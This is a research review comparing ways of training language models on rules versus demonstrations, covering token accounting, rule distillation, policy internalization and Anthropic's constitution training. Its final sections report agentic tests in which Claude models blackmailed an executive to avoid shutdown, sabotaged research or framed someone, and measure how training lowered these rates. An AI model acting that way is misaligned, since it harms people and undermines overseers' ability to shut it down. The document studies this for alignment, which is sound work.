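Any estimate from these ciphers of how many demonstrations one program is worth would depend on how skewed the demonstrations were. The mixed arm probably also trained on more material than either of the other arms. An arm with the same number of evenly spread demonstrations would test the first point, and an arm that replaces the mixed arm's code with extra skewed demonstrations would test the second.

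### What the same files look like under different counts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 refund conversations and 1,000 documents about the refund policy, each 750 tokens long. The loss is computed on nearly all the tokens in a document, but only on the assistant's reply in a conversation, which is 15 tokens, or 2%. The developer trains for three passes with 32 items in each batch.

| What is counted | 1,000 conversations | 1,000 documents |
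|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| Tokens over all passes | 2.25 million | 2.25 million |
| Loss-bearing tokens over all passes | 45,000 | 2.25 million |
| Optimizer steps | 94 | 94 |
| Distinct cases | Up to 1,000 | Anything from none to thousands |
| Generation cost | Small if a template fills in the details | A model writes every page |
| Human effort | Someone decides or checks each answer | Someone writes and approves the rule |

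The arms are equal on three of these counts and differ by a factor of 50 on another. If the developer matches loss-bearing tokens instead, they need 50 conversations for each document. The conversation arm then has 50,000 items and processes 112.5 million tokens over the three passes. Either choice is acceptable, but if a paper reports only "matched tokens", readers can't tell which one was used.

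These proportions come from a real dataset. Baines and colleagues trained on 8,192 conversations of 300 to 1,200 tokens, in which the reply was typically just a run number and the name of the chosen crew. To test conflicting training, they changed 164 of the conversations so that the answers went against the documents. In different places they give the size of this set as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens, and compare it with as many as 190 million tokens of documents. At 750 tokens each, 164 conversations come to 123,000 tokens, of which about 2,460 bear loss in each pass. The documents outweigh the conflicting conversations by about 1,000 to 1 using the 180,000 figure, or by about 77,000 to 1 counting only the conversation tokens that bear loss.

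How much each token counts toward the loss is also adjustable. The usual method gives prompt tokens a weight of zero, but *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes training 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) mentions 0.01 as a default prompt weight in earlier work with GPT models. At that weight, the 735 prompt tokens of a refund conversation raise its effective total from 15 tokens to about 22. At a weight of 1, the total is 750, the same as for the document.

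Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that putting loss on the prompt helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. Refund conversations fit that description. They attribute the benefit to less overfitting, so the extra tokens may help without carrying any information about the rule. For example, a customer's account of a broken kettle does not reveal what the shop will decide. Putting loss on the prompts to close the gap in loss-bearing tokens therefore does not increase how much the examples teach about refunds.

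The exchange rate of 100 examples to one program text also depends on the unit. Suppose a program text has 40 tokens, a worked solution 60 and a bare answer 3. A hundred worked solutions then have 6,000 loss-bearing tokens, 150 times as many as the program text. A hundred bare answers have 300, only 7.5 times as many. Cook and colleagues found that one text could replace up to 100 examples in both conditions, but measured in tokens, that rate is twenty times higher for worked solutions than for bare answers.

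### Which count to match

A developer deciding how to spend a budget should count money and people's time first. Programs are a poor guide to what examples of a policy will cost, because running a program gives the correct answer for free, while a company has to decide the right answer to a refund request. Cook and colleagues paid just over 500 dollars for all their data generation and GPT-4o fine-tuning. If a company needs two hours to agree on the wording of a rule and two minutes to check a conversation, checking a hundred conversations takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, so writing the rule takes 40% less time. If the rule is disputed and lawyers need a week to settle it, checking the conversations is faster.

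Either the documents or the conversations can cost more to generate. Baines and colleagues built their conversations from 100 templates that a model had written once as code, so producing another thousand conversations cost almost nothing. For their documents, one model planned the material, several others wrote pages and edited their own work, and another reviewed the result. In many chat datasets, though, a strong model writes every answer, so the conversations may cost more than the documents.

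The total number of tokens over all passes is a fair approximation of the compute used, because the model processes the prompt whether or not it learns to predict it. Reinforcement learning adds the tokens that the model writes during training. In the retroactive experiments, the model made eight attempts at each problem, so a budget that counted only the problems would leave out most of the compute.

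The number of optimizer steps is the number of times training updated the weights, which matters if the concern is that one arm simply moved further from the starting model. It is a poor measure of how much text went into those updates. Baines and colleagues used 262,144 tokens per step for documents and 32 conversations per step for demonstrations. With 15-token replies, a demonstration step has about 480 loss-bearing tokens, less than a five-hundredth as many as a document step. The two stages also used different learning rates, so even equal numbers of steps would not mean that the weights had moved equally far.

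The number of loss-bearing tokens can vary between batches in a single run. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch's loss-bearing tokens to a standard number. A batch with four times the standard number gets twice the usual rate. If both arms here used such a rule, the documents would get a much higher learning rate than the demonstrations, which is a reason to check whether the training software does anything similar.

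In Cook and colleagues' comparison, with batches of 32 and five passes, training on 100 program texts takes about 16 steps if nothing else is mixed in, while training on a hundred executions of each program takes about 1,563. The program texts did as well with about a hundredth of the updates, which supports the claim that they are efficient. But both arms used the same fixed learning rate, and a rate that suits 16 steps may not suit 1,563.

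Distinct cases are the right unit for measuring how many separate situations a model needs to see before it learns a rule. Token counts are misleading here because a long conversation about a kettle is still one case. Cases are harder to count in documents because one memo may work through several. An experimenter can have a second model list every concrete decision in each document, then check a sample by hand. If one arm trains on documents containing a thousand such decisions and the other trains on a thousand conversations, the two arms see roughly the same number of cases, but the comparison is no longer a clean contrast between rules and examples.

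An experiment that measures what rule text adds to a fixed set of demonstrations should match its two arms on as many counts as possible. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes close to this. Its main runs all divide the training text into the same number of fixed-length windows, in the same order, and differ only in what the windows contain. For the refund policy, both arms could receive identical conversations in identical positions, with a policy document in one arm wherever the other has an unrelated document of the same length. Tokens, steps and order would then match. When documents replace conversations altogether, the arms can't match on every count, so the experimenter has to choose which one to match and report the rest.

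The most common mistake is to count only the demonstrations. A claim that rule text reduces the number of demonstrations needed may be correct but still leave out a large amount of training data. In Model Spec midtraining, for example, the reduction does not account for the document tokens.

### Equal tokens through repetition

The simplest way to match a large document arm is to repeat the demonstrations until the totals are equal. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) does this to check whether its method's gains came merely from more training. The method trains a model on documents, then on questions and answers about them, and finally tries to restore general abilities. The control arm repeated the questions and answers for 11 to 21 passes, until it had used as many tokens as the first two stages.

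On one collection of documents, the repetition raised accuracy by 4.9 points for a Llama model and 4.4 for Qwen3-4B, compared with a short run on the same questions. On a second collection, it left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered Qwen's by 2.9 points. The staged method was more accurate than repetition in three of the four combinations of model and collection. More training therefore explains part of the staged method's gain on the first collection, but none on the second.

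The control is a good test of whether a developer with a fixed set of questions and some spare computing time should repeat the questions or add documents. It does not show how documents compare with the same number of new questions, and a model on its twenty-first pass may gain very little from each further token. Testing whether documents beat demonstrations in general requires an arm with new demonstrations.

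Adding rephrasings also has diminishing returns. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) added increasing numbers of machine-written rephrasings to 200 million tokens of web text. The baseline already repeated the real text for a tuned number of passes. Loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 with more rephrasings, levelling off at about 32 per document. At that point the rephrasings helped about as much as having 1.48 times the original text. These results come from pretraining a small model, so the number 32 may not carry over to training on a policy. The gains probably level off there too, so a study with 5 rewordings per rule and one with 50 can get different estimates of the value of a thousand more tokens.

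### Reading an exchange rate from whole curves

Testing at a single budget shows how each method performs at only one point. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, compared two methods across a range of training set sizes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify text. The first method put each input into a sentence with a gap to fill, such as a question followed by a blank for "yes" or "no". The second trained a generic classifier without such wording. They started with 10 training examples and increased the number in steps up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

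Their measure is the average data advantage. Let *n*(*a*) be the number of examples a method needs to reach accuracy *a*. Over the range of accuracies that both methods reach, from *a*₁ to *a*₂, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{1}{a_2 - a_1} \int_{a_1}^{a_2} \left[ n_{\text{plain}}(a) - n_{\text{prompt}}(a) \right] da.$$

This is the horizontal distance between the two learning curves, averaged over their height. The same calculation works for rule text, with demonstrations alone in place of the plain classifier. Here is a possible result for the refund policy.

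| Accuracy on refund requests | Demonstrations needed without rule text | Demonstrations needed with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 70% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 1,700 | −100 |

If we draw straight lines between these points, the rule text saves an average of 100, 110 and 0 demonstrations in the three intervals, so it is worth 70 demonstrations on average. An experimenter who tested only at 200 demonstrations would see the rule-text arm ahead, at about 74% against 70%, while one who tested only at 1,600 would see it slightly behind, at about 89% against 90%. They could publish opposite conclusions, each correct for the budget tested. The curve also shows that the average of 70 is no use to a developer who needs 90%.

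Le Scao and Rush found that the value of a prompt varied widely between tasks. On MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it was worth about 3,500 examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was worth about 750, and on a small dataset called CB, 90. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt hurt performance, and its value was about minus 420 examples. The estimate for one reasoning task was 288, plus or minus 242. Their prompts stayed in the input during testing, so the results don't directly measure the value of rules that a model has to remember from training. But they make it doubtful that a rule text is worth the same number of examples for every policy.

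They also checked how much of the advantage came from the meaning of the words by replacing answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. The version with names was still worth about 3,350 examples on MNLI but only 12 on CB. A comparable control for rule text would train on documents of the same kind that state a different, irrelevant policy. If these documents are worth nearly as many examples as the real ones, most of the benefit has little to do with the rule.

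The average depends on how one scales accuracy. Giving more weight to gains near the top raised the prompt's advantage on some of Le Scao and Rush's tasks and lowered it on others, so an experimenter should fix the scale before seeing the results. Their full set of curves took 1,892 training runs, but a coarser version is feasible for current models. Training two arms at four budgets, each double the one before, with three seeds takes 24 runs. That is enough to reveal a crossing like the one in the table if the runs vary by no more than about a point.

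For a method with a preparatory stage, like Programming by Backprop, the comparison should also vary the number of rules. An experimenter could teach 10, 30, 100 and 300 new rules and plot the total training budget against the number of rules, once with stage one included and once without. This would measure the break-even point directly. The figure of 30 is only inferred from a comparison in which both sides had stage one.

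## Task rules and company policies: training on answers written with the rule in view

"Training on rules" can mean several different procedures, and some train the model only on demonstrations. For example, a shop could put its refund policy in a strong model's prompt, have that model answer a thousand customers, and train its own model on the messages and answers. The policy influenced every answer, but its text is not in the training data. The table applies six procedures to the customer who opened a blender and wants a refund after 9 days.

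| Procedure | What the model trains on | Policy in the prompt at use | How to count the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the policy | A staff handbook that states the policy | No | Rule text |
| Keeping the policy in the prompt | The policy and the customer's message, then a refusal | Yes | Demonstrations of applying a policy in the prompt |
| Writing answers with the policy in view | The message, then a refusal | No | Demonstrations |
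| Writing reasoning with the policy in view | The message, then reasoning that cites the rule on opened items, then a refusal | No | Demonstrations mixed with rule text |
| Grading with the policy in view | The message and the model's own replies, each with a score | No | Reinforcement learning |
| Pairing good and bad answers | The message, with a refusal marked as better than a refund | No | Preference pairs |

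When a developer removes the policy before training on written answers, the policy can affect the trained model only through the wording of those answers. If the strong model would have written the same refusals without the policy, the training file and the result would be the same. Showing the strong model the policy helps by making more answers correct or by changing the reasons they give. A fair comparison therefore needs equally correct answers in every arm that uses demonstrations.

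Deliberative alignment is an early example of writing reasoning with the policy in view. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first method to align reasoning models with curated reasoning data. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a teacher model receives a user's prompt together with the relevant policies, and writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results, and a student model then learns to produce the reasoning and answer from the user's prompt alone. There is also a reinforcement learning stage, in which a judge model scores answers against the safety specification, according to BlueDot. Anthropic's temporary system prompts are a related technique, and the Model Spec midtraining paper uses deliberative alignment as a baseline.

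OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents its method as directly teaching models the text of safety specifications. That is partly right, because the student learns to predict any policy passages quoted in the reasoning. But those passages appear only alongside cases they help decide, so a rule that no training prompt calls for may never appear. One could measure how much the passages contribute by adding an arm with the same answers but no policy quotations in the reasoning.

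### Rule distillation

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, report that learning from rules takes fewer samples and generalizes better than learning from examples. They taught three rules, one at a time:

- **Arithmetic:** a new operation, written "@@@", adds two numbers and then adds 1.
- **Safety:** the model must refuse harmful questions but answer harmless ones, even when the user tells it to play a character without restrictions.
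- **Sentiment:** the model must be negative about the environmental policies of an invented president called Bob, and positive about the rest of his politics.

The main model was Alpaca2-LoRA-13B, a version of LLaMA2-13B trained to follow instructions. It was trained on 4 to 32 examples of the arithmetic rule and 8 to 64 examples of each other rule, with five seeds.

In rule distillation, a teacher model sees the rule and a question, while the student sees only the question. The student trains to imitate the teacher by minimizing

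$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \alpha L_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The output term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each token of the answer. The hidden term is the mean squared difference between their normalized internal activations, averaged over layers and tokens. The researchers set α to 10,000 because the hidden term was very small. The original model often misapplied a rule even with the rule in its prompt, so the researchers corrected its wrong answers by hand and fine-tuned it on the corrected set before using it as the teacher.

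The table gives the average of the two success rates that each rule requires, such as refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones.

| Examples | Safety, ordinary fine-tuning | Safety, rule distillation | Sentiment, ordinary fine-tuning | Sentiment, rule distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.9% | 74.6% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| 16 | 75.4% | 83.4% | 62.8% | 68.3% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 81.6% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
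| 64 | 76.0% | 82.4% | 70.3% | 78.2% |

Rule distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4 to 10 points throughout. With 64 sentiment examples, both methods correctly criticized Bob's environmental policies about 85% of the time, but the distilled model was correctly positive about his other policies 73% of the time, compared with 55% after ordinary fine-tuning. On arithmetic, rule distillation reached 97% with 32 examples, and it also did better on three- and four-digit numbers after training on smaller ones.

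The baseline, ordinary fine-tuning, used the same questions and answers as distillation. The original model wrote the answers with the rule in its prompt, and the researchers corrected them. The study therefore compares two ways of training on the same demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the student only the next token, whereas distillation also provides the teacher's probabilities for every alternative and thousands of internal values per layer. These values can contain information about the rule that is missing from the wording of the answer.

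The results depended heavily on the internal values. Without the hidden term, arithmetic accuracy fell from 97% to 28% with 32 examples and from 85% to 6% with 16. A developer who has only the teacher's written answers cannot use this part of the method.

It is still unclear how much the rule itself contributed. The original model got only 2% of the arithmetic questions right when its prompt contained three examples and no rule, so the rule helped before any training. But the teacher in the main comparison had also trained on the examples. A better control would be to fine-tune a teacher without the rule and train a student to match that teacher's activations. Rule distillation also used more computation, because the teacher went through up to 10 passes of fine-tuning before the student's 20.

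The sample counts are not a good basis for estimating how many examples a rule can replace. Increasing the number of examples from 64 to 128 made every method worse on the safety and sentiment tasks. The safety examples also had little variety, because all 64 came from combining questions with eight role-playing prompts.

### Long policies for customer-service agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, studied policies for models that look up records and use tools to complete requests. They sorted the statements in a policy into four types and generated different training material for each.

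| Type of statement | Example from an airline's policy | Added training material |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds take 5 to 7 business days | Paraphrases and questions about the policy |
| Behavioural | Get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking | The same, plus 1,000 sample scenarios per statement |
| Simple conditional | Cancel only trips that have not begun | The same kinds of question, plus 5,000 worked scenarios per statement |
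| Complex conditional | The number of free bags depends on membership and cabin class | As for simple conditions |

The researchers trained the model on this material with loss on every token, including the questions, which is why they call the method continued pretraining. They then used ordinary supervised training on 1,000 to 30,000 trajectories, which are full records of an agent reasoning, using tools and finishing a request. In each prompt, they replaced the policy with an identifier to help the model recall it.

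Despite the name, most of the pretraining data consisted of worked questions and answers. A policy with five tasks, each with five values to calculate, could produce 5 × 5 × 5,000 = 125,000 scenarios, compared with fewer than 1,000 paraphrases and questions about what the policy states. The data also included the trajectories used later. For this comparison, it is a large set of demonstrations with some rule text added.

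The researchers varied the difficulty of a policy by nesting its if-then conditions one, two or three levels deep. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B completed a request with every action correct.

| Levels of conditions | 1,000 trajectories alone | With policy material | 30,000 trajectories alone | With policy material | Untrained model with the policy in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 44% | 78% | 80% | 82% |
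| 2 | 2% | 27% | 42% | 57% | 62% |
| 3 | 1% | 16% | 36% | 47% | 53% |

With few trajectories, the policy material helped most on simple policies, adding 41 points on those with one level of conditions and 15 on those with three. With 30,000 trajectories, it added 11 to 15 points on the harder policies but only 2 on the simplest, because trajectories alone were enough to learn those. Qwen2.5-32B, which could barely complete these tasks with the policy in its prompt, showed the same pattern and improved much more. Adding the policy material to 30,000 trajectories raised its score on the hardest policies from 52% to 85%.

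The amounts of training data were far from equal. In the setting with 1,000 trajectories, the policy-trained model may have seen up to 125 worked scenarios for every trajectory. The extra material therefore reduces the number of trajectories needed, which are expensive to collect, but not necessarily the total number of examples.

Two further arms on the hardest policies help separate the causes of the gain. In one, the researchers moved the policy material into the supervised stage. With 30,000 trajectories, the success rate was 42%, compared with 36% for trajectories alone and 47% for the full method. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from having more material, and the rest from using it in a separate stage with loss on every token. The other arm kept the separate stage but left out the worked scenarios, and reached 44%. The worked scenarios were by far the largest part of the data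 but accounted for only 3 of the 11 points gained.

The results don't show that rule text produced the other 8 points, because that arm still had the behavioural examples and trained on the trajectories in both stages. A control trained on just the trajectories in both stages would show how much this repetition matters. All the results also come from single runs, so a difference of 3 points could be chance.

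The source of the reasoning affected the success rate about as much as the policy material did. In the main experiments, the researchers constructed the reasoning by hand. When they replaced it with reasoning that Qwen3-32B generated itself, the success rate with 30,000 trajectories rose from 36% to 46% without the policy material, and from 47% to 58% with it.

The trained models were also much worse at handling policy changes. Given an entirely new policy in its prompt, Qwen3-32B completed 53% of requests before training, but at most 8% after training with the policy material and 2% after training on trajectories alone. When the prompt changed only part of the learned policy, the best result for the full method was 25%. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, putting the new limit in the prompt might not be enough, and the shop may have to retrain the model.

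On τ-bench, an existing benchmark for customer-service agents, the policy material raised the success rate from 23.5% to 28.7%. The untrained model with the policy in its prompt scored 27.0%. These percentages match 27, 33 and 31 of 115 tasks, so the full method beat prompting by two tasks in a single run, too few to show that it is more accurate. The practical reason to train on the policy is that the method shortened the input by about 35%.

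### Keeping the rule in the prompt

A model trained with a rule in its prompt may learn to depend on having the rule there. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model with the rule in every training prompt. After training on 32 sentiment examples, the model scored 95.1% with the rule in the test prompt and 48.7% without it. Training had made the model much better at applying the rule when the prompt included it, but had barely improved on the untrained model's 48.0% without the rule.

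Rule-following fine-tuning keeps the rule in the prompt. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They gave the model a short program for adding numbers digit by digit and trained it to quote each line before carrying it out. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right. A model trained on worked steps without the program got fewer than 40% right. However, that model didn't have the program at test time either, so the comparison changes both the training method and the information in the test prompt. Rule-following fine-tuning also computes the loss on the quoted lines, so the model is trained partly on the rule text itself.

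Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, tested whether this skill carries over to new rules. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 310,000 samples from 76 tasks, each with its own rule in the prompt. They then trained the models on 5,000 samples of a new task with inputs of length 1 to 5, and tested them on inputs of up to length 30. The 32-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy even at length 30. Without the initial training on the 76 tasks, rule-following fine-tuning sometimes did worse than training on worked steps or even on answers alone.

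All methods had the same number of samples and steps on the new task, but the preliminary stage used 62 times as many samples. It also included inputs of up to length 15, while the other models trained only on inputs of length 5 or less. Some of the improvement on long inputs may therefore come from practice with length. The researchers found that the models made fewer mistakes in counting how often to repeat a step, but this would be expected whether or not the improvement came from practice with length.

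Most of the rules were Python programs, but in one test, models that had practised on programs received the new rule in English. The preliminary stage still helped on inputs of length 12 to 30. This is encouraging for a shop that wants a model to read and apply whatever refund policy is in its prompt, though leaving the policy out of the prompt requires a different kind of training.

### Pairing compliant answers with violations

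*Specalign* trains a model on both answers written with the rules in view and examples of what not to do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built ten smaller specifications of 8 to 13 rules each from OpenAI's Model Spec. One model wrote prompts designed to provoke a violation, another answered them, and a judge checked each answer against the specification. When an answer broke a rule, the model about to be trained wrote a compliant answer to the same prompt with the specification in view. The two answers formed a training pair that did not include the specification.

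The models were then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They were also trained on general instruction data. Each specification produced 277 to 720 pairs at an average of about 4 cents per pair, so the largest set cost less than 30 dollars.

| Model | Mean compliance before | Mean compliance after |
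|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance improved for every model on every specification, by 0.02 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports these as absolute gains of 1.8% to 26.9%, but those percentages are relative to the starting scores. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests on one test, and usually on another, so they had not simply become more cautious.

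A preference pair contains information that a single demonstration lacks. A reply that refuses a refund for an opened blender shows one correct decision, but not which parts of the reply matter. Pairing it with a similar reply that grants the refund shows that the decision is the part that matters. Preference pairs should therefore be a separate arm of the comparison, even though the preferred reply in each pair is an ordinary demonstration.

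The baselines test other parts of SpecAlign. Two used the same pairs with different training algorithms, and SpecAlign did better than both on Llama. Two others generated their data differently, and another used only general instruction data. No baseline trained on the compliant answers alone, which would show how much the violations add, or on documents stating the same 8 to 13 rules.

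## Anthropic's constitution training: the same content as documents and as conversations

Comparisons of documents with conversations usually change the information along with the format. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of training its models to act in line with their constitution, Kutasov and colleagues came close to separating the two by turning documents about the constitution into chats with nearly the same wording. They also ran several experiments comparing different kinds of demonstration, though people often cite these as evidence that teaching principles works better than giving examples.

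Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mostly as explanation. They set a few absolute limits but otherwise give reasons and priorities for the model to weigh. They worry that a model may draw the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. For instance, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself first. Any result from training on this text is therefore about explained rules.

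### Turning documents into chats

The researchers started with several sets of synthetic documents. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, others described how Claude tends to behave, and others described what Claude prefers. To turn each document into a chat, Claude wrote a user question that the document could answer after light rewording. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

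In the refund example, a handbook page about opened items would become the assistant's answer to "How do you treat opened items?" The assistant would recite the policy but never decide a customer's refund request. Because these chats state the rule without demonstrating it, the experiment compares formats for rule text and doesn't show whether to train on rules or demonstrations.

Every set of documents produced better scores than its chat version on tests of factual recall and hallucination. The documents did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values and beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues consider the open-ended test closer to a test of behaviour, which chat training generally improves.

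They suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, so it readily absorbs new facts in that form, whereas chat training mainly teaches it how to use facts it has already learned. If the assistant in a training chat makes many unfamiliar claims, the model might learn either that the claims are true or that the assistant makes things up on this subject. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents worked better.

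They cite *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) as having found the same advantage for documents, but in that study's chat experiment the advantage depended on which tokens the loss covered. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on invented facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Chats did worse than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, but just as well when it also covered the user's messages. The chat format was therefore not enough to cause the disadvantage, and a conversion experiment needs to control which tokens the loss covers.

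Why those extra tokens helped is unclear. In the example chat that Slocum and colleagues print, the user asks about temperature standards in about 40 words without naming a temperature, and the assistant replies in about 180 words that state the 450°F figure several times. Putting loss on the user's message therefore adds some training but no further statement of the fact. The assistant also makes the same false claims in both versions, so the change should not have closed the gap if chats had failed because they taught the model that the assistant fabricates. Anthropic's explanation could still be right about its hallucination test, which measures something different from belief in one invented fact.

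The conversion also changes the speaker. Anthropic's instructions for writing documents specify a third party's account of Claude, while in a chat the assistant describes itself. The conversion may reduce variety too, because blog posts and podcast transcripts all become answers to questions. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. Direct questions test recall, so lost variety probably doesn't explain the chats' poor recall.

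A tighter version of this control would change one feature at a time. It could follow *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026), which compares four training formats made from the same document, keeps the rest of the training procedure fixed, and specifies which tokens count toward the loss in each format. A similar comparison for the refund policy could use a 500-token handbook page and a 30-token question.

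| Version of the page | Loss-bearing tokens |
|---|---|
| The page as a document | 500 |
| A chat with the page as the answer, loss on the answer only | 500 |
| The same chat, loss on the question too | 530 |
| A printed question-and-answer column with the same words | 530 |

The column and the chat with full loss differ only in the markers that show who is speaking, so a gap between them would come from the chat format. A gap between the two chats would come from putting loss on the question.

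Patel and Raffel matched the number of tokens more strictly when they converted documents into instruction-and-answer pairs. They generated six pairs per document, then kept a random selection, about three on average, whose total length, including the instruction and answer labels, did not exceed the document's. This matches the token counts but can discard content, such as a policy's exception for opened items. Anthropic's conversion keeps almost all the content because the answer nearly repeats the document.

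### Demonstrations of declining and of giving advice

The demonstration experiments instead tested whether a model working as an agent would do something unethical when it had the opportunity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. The model monitors a company's email and finds out that an executive, who is having an affair, is about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues used three such scenarios, which offered chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three.

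| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Training tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declined temptations, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Declined temptations, more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | Not reported | 19% |

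For the first training set, the researchers generated scenarios much like those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts had surprisingly little effect, given their similarity to the test. Selecting responses with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training was even less effective.

The most effective temporary instructions for drawing out better reasoning were to oppose deception, admit uncertainty, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. In a sample response written with these instructions, the assistant notes that changing performance data would falsify records, then proposes documenting the unfair measure and raising it through proper channels. In a sample written without them, the assistant mostly discusses the dangers of a rival system and rejects sabotage at the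 end.

The assistant declined in both sets, so the improvement from 15% to 3% did not come from more correct decisions. The number of examples probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers got similar results when they cut the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. But the better responses also state principles, such as that the assistant must work openly within established rules, so they are demonstrations that contain some rule text. Adding an arm whose responses make the same decisions but give equally long practical explanations would show whether the ethical content mattered or whether any careful explanation would have the same effect.

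In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a new limit, says that the decision should involve operations staff, company leaders and possibly regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on the 85-million-token set of temptations, hence the reported 28-fold gain in efficiency.

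### Who wrote the responses

The last step in making the advice data had the largest effect. A model instructed to follow the constitution wrote the first version of each response. Claude then read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better. Without this rewrite, the trained model's misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% before training. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

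A result this large can decide a comparison between rule text and demonstrations. If documents had brought the same model down to 10%, they would have beaten the advice data without the final rewrite but lost to the advice data with it. Anthropic's documents also went through drafting, rewriting and scoring, so a fair comparison needs demonstrations prepared with similar care. The experimenter should report which model wrote the responses, what instructions it had, and how many rounds of revision and filtering followed.

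Claude Sonnet 4 both generated this data and was trained on it, so the improvement didn't require a stronger teacher. In the temptation data, a filter ensured that every response made the right decision, but rewriting a piece of advice can change the recommendation as well as the reasoning, tone and length. The 18-point difference shows that response quality matters a great deal, but better ethical reasoning may not account for all of it.

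In the main comparisons in *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) used the same model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to write all the training prompts and responses, then trained that model on them. All the data were single-turn chats, and they again measured the effect with a version of Anthropic's agentic test.

| Supervised training of Qwen 3.6-27B | Who wrote the responses | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
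| None | – | 79.1% |
| About 15,000 simpler prompts, answered with the specification in view | The same model | 11.6% |
| About 14,000 dilemmas, best of 16 answers written with the specification in view | The same model | 3.8% |
| About 1,900 curated safety examples | Stronger outside models supervised the data | 27.2% |

The two self-generated sets have the same author, the same specification and similar numbers of prompts, so the gap between them must come from the dilemmas, the selection of answers or chance. The outside dataset differs in author, prompts and size, so its weaker result doesn't show that a model learns best from its own writing. When Zhang and colleagues tried smaller sets of dilemmas, the rate was 9.8% with an eighth of the data, 1.1% with a quarter and 3.3% with half, so differences of a few points may be weak evidence about the method.

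The comparison has no control model trained on answers the model wrote without any specification, so it can't separate the effect of having the specification in view from the effect of practice at answering dilemmas. The trained model cites sections of the specification in its reasoning. When the researchers switched off reasoning at test time, its misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, compared with 84.0% for the untrained model without reasoning. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the model writing out its reasoning before acting.

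### How far the training data lies from the test

Low misconduct scores after training on near-copies of a test may not carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues checked this with an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. They report in the shorter version of their article that training on scenarios close to the test did not improve scores on this assessment. The model trained on advice scored best overall on it, ahead of models trained on temptations with ten and nearly thirty times as many tokens.

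Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern, though they also differ from each other in many other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic temptations, and it almost never committed blackmail in the test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the temptations.

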